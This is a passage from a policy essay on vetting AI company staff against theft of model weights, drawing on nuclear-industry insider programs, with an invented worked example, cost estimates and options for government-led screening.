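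Like NRC inspectors, inspectors at an AI company would find missing paperwork more easily than bad judgment. They would also need protection from political pressure. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen leader after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. An inspection office open to that kind of pressure could use its access to personnel files to punish a company the government disliked.

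### A worked example

Consider an invented company with 3,000 employees, 300 of whom can reach model weights. By the nuclear test of what each person could do, another 50 people belong with the 300 because they can grant access, alter security logs or open the vetting files. A further 550 can read secret training methods or change the data, code or safeguards of an unreleased model. The program would then cover 900 people:

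| Group | People | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical group | 350 | Five years of employment, court records, credit, references, outside business and foreign ties; rechecks every three years |
| Other covered staff | 550 | Three years of employment, court records and references; rechecks every five years |
| Everyone else | 2,100 | Identity, recent employment and degrees when hired |

All 900 would complete annual training and report their own arrests and outside jobs. Managers would confirm every month who still needed access to the weights, much as nuclear managers do for vital areas. A reviewing official would make the access decisions, and no executive could get access without that official's approval. The company would skip psychological tests and random drug tests.

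For a rough yearly cost, suppose a fifth of each group leaves and the company replaces them. The prices below are assumptions, except that $500,000 is the top of the pay range that Ma reports for counterintelligence staff:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on new hires | 70 at $500, 110 at $200 and 420 at $50 | $78,000 |
| Rechecks | About 227 at $150 | $34,000 |
| Training and supervisors' reviews | 900 people, 2.5 hours each at $200 an hour | $450,000 |
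| Reviewing official and four investigators | Five at $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Audits and outside appeals | Fixed sum | $200,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $3.3 million** |

That is about $3,600 for each covered person. Vetting the current 900 at the start would add a one-time cost of $285,000. Screening prices have little effect on the yearly total, which would rise to only $3.7 million if every check cost five times as much. A large developer may already employ the investigators, who account for most of the cost.

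Delays could cost nearly as much as the program itself. If each of the 180 new people in covered jobs waited three weeks for clearance and lost half their usual output, with the lost half worth $5,000 a week, the company would lose another $2.7 million a year. It could avoid much of this by starting the checks when a candidate accepts the job and giving new hires less sensitive work until the results arrive.

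The reason to leave out the other nuclear tests is that they would add little security for how intrusive they are, not that they would cost too much. Psychological assessments for the critical group would cost about $140,000 a year at $1,000 each, and random drug tests for half of the 900 people would cost $27,000 at $60 each.

The company's best investment might be to reduce the number of people with direct access to the weights from 300. Suppose 200 of them could do their jobs with software that lets them run the model but not copy it. If all 300 are equally likely to steal the weights, removing those 200 people's direct access would cut the risk by two-thirds. Vetting would have to stop two out of three would-be thieves to cut the risk as much, and nobody has shown that it can. DiMolfetta and Croxton report that researchers who commented on the alleged recording at OpenAI also called for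 tighter controls on what employees can access.

### Full adoption, a lighter program or government vetting

The best argument for adopting the whole nuclear model is that stolen weights can't be recovered. A company that vets carefully faces delays and may lose recruits to a less careful rival, so voluntary vetting will tend to be too weak. A common legal standard would remove that disadvantage. Mitch and colleagues say government-led regimes and strict standards could be justified if policymakers believe advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. But this argument supports common rules and outside enforcement more than it supports each test in the nuclear model, and copying the psychological and drug tests would reduce staff goodwill for the sake of the model's weakest parts.

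Supporters of a lighter program would scale the checks to the possible harm. Just Security takes this view and notes that *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also proposes graduated vetting. The NRC's lighter program offers a precedent, but it applies only to plants that can show sabotage would do little harm. An equivalent AI company would have models well behind the best freely available ones, so a thief would gain little. For the most powerful models, the same reasoning supports strict checks on the people who could steal or alter them.

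Grading also requires someone to decide how dangerous a model is. Nuclear engineers can calculate a radiation dose and compare it with a legal limit. AI companies have no equally settled measure, and each has a reason to understate the danger of its own models. An outside body would have to set the levels, or at least review them.

The case for government vetting rests on information that companies can't get. Mitch and colleagues describe three forms:

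- **Security clearances:** The government would investigate AI staff and keep monitoring them, but only US citizens would be eligible.
- **Tailored investigations:** The government would look for specific risks, such as links to foreign intelligence agencies, and leave the decision to the company. This could include foreign staff but would need new legal authority.
- **Pass-fail screening:** Companies would submit names, and an agency would compare them with security databases.

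Pass-fail screening has precedents. A former federal program for chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism, and port workers still undergo similar checks. But databases contain errors, and a person with no known ties to terrorism who steals for money would pass.

Government help may already be available to companies that want it. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House told security agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, a deadline that passed in early October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't require any agency to offer it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and includes personnel security in a proposed national program to protect AI from the most capable states.

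Requiring clearances for everyone would have the biggest drawbacks. If 40% of the invented company's critical group were not US citizens, 140 people would lose their access, however trustworthy they were. The agency that handles clearances also had a large backlog in 2025. Pass-fail screening for the critical group, with the company making the final decision, would be much closer to the nuclear division of labor. Engineers would still need a way to appeal to someone who could see the secret evidence, because a company told only that an engineer had failed could not recognize a mistake.
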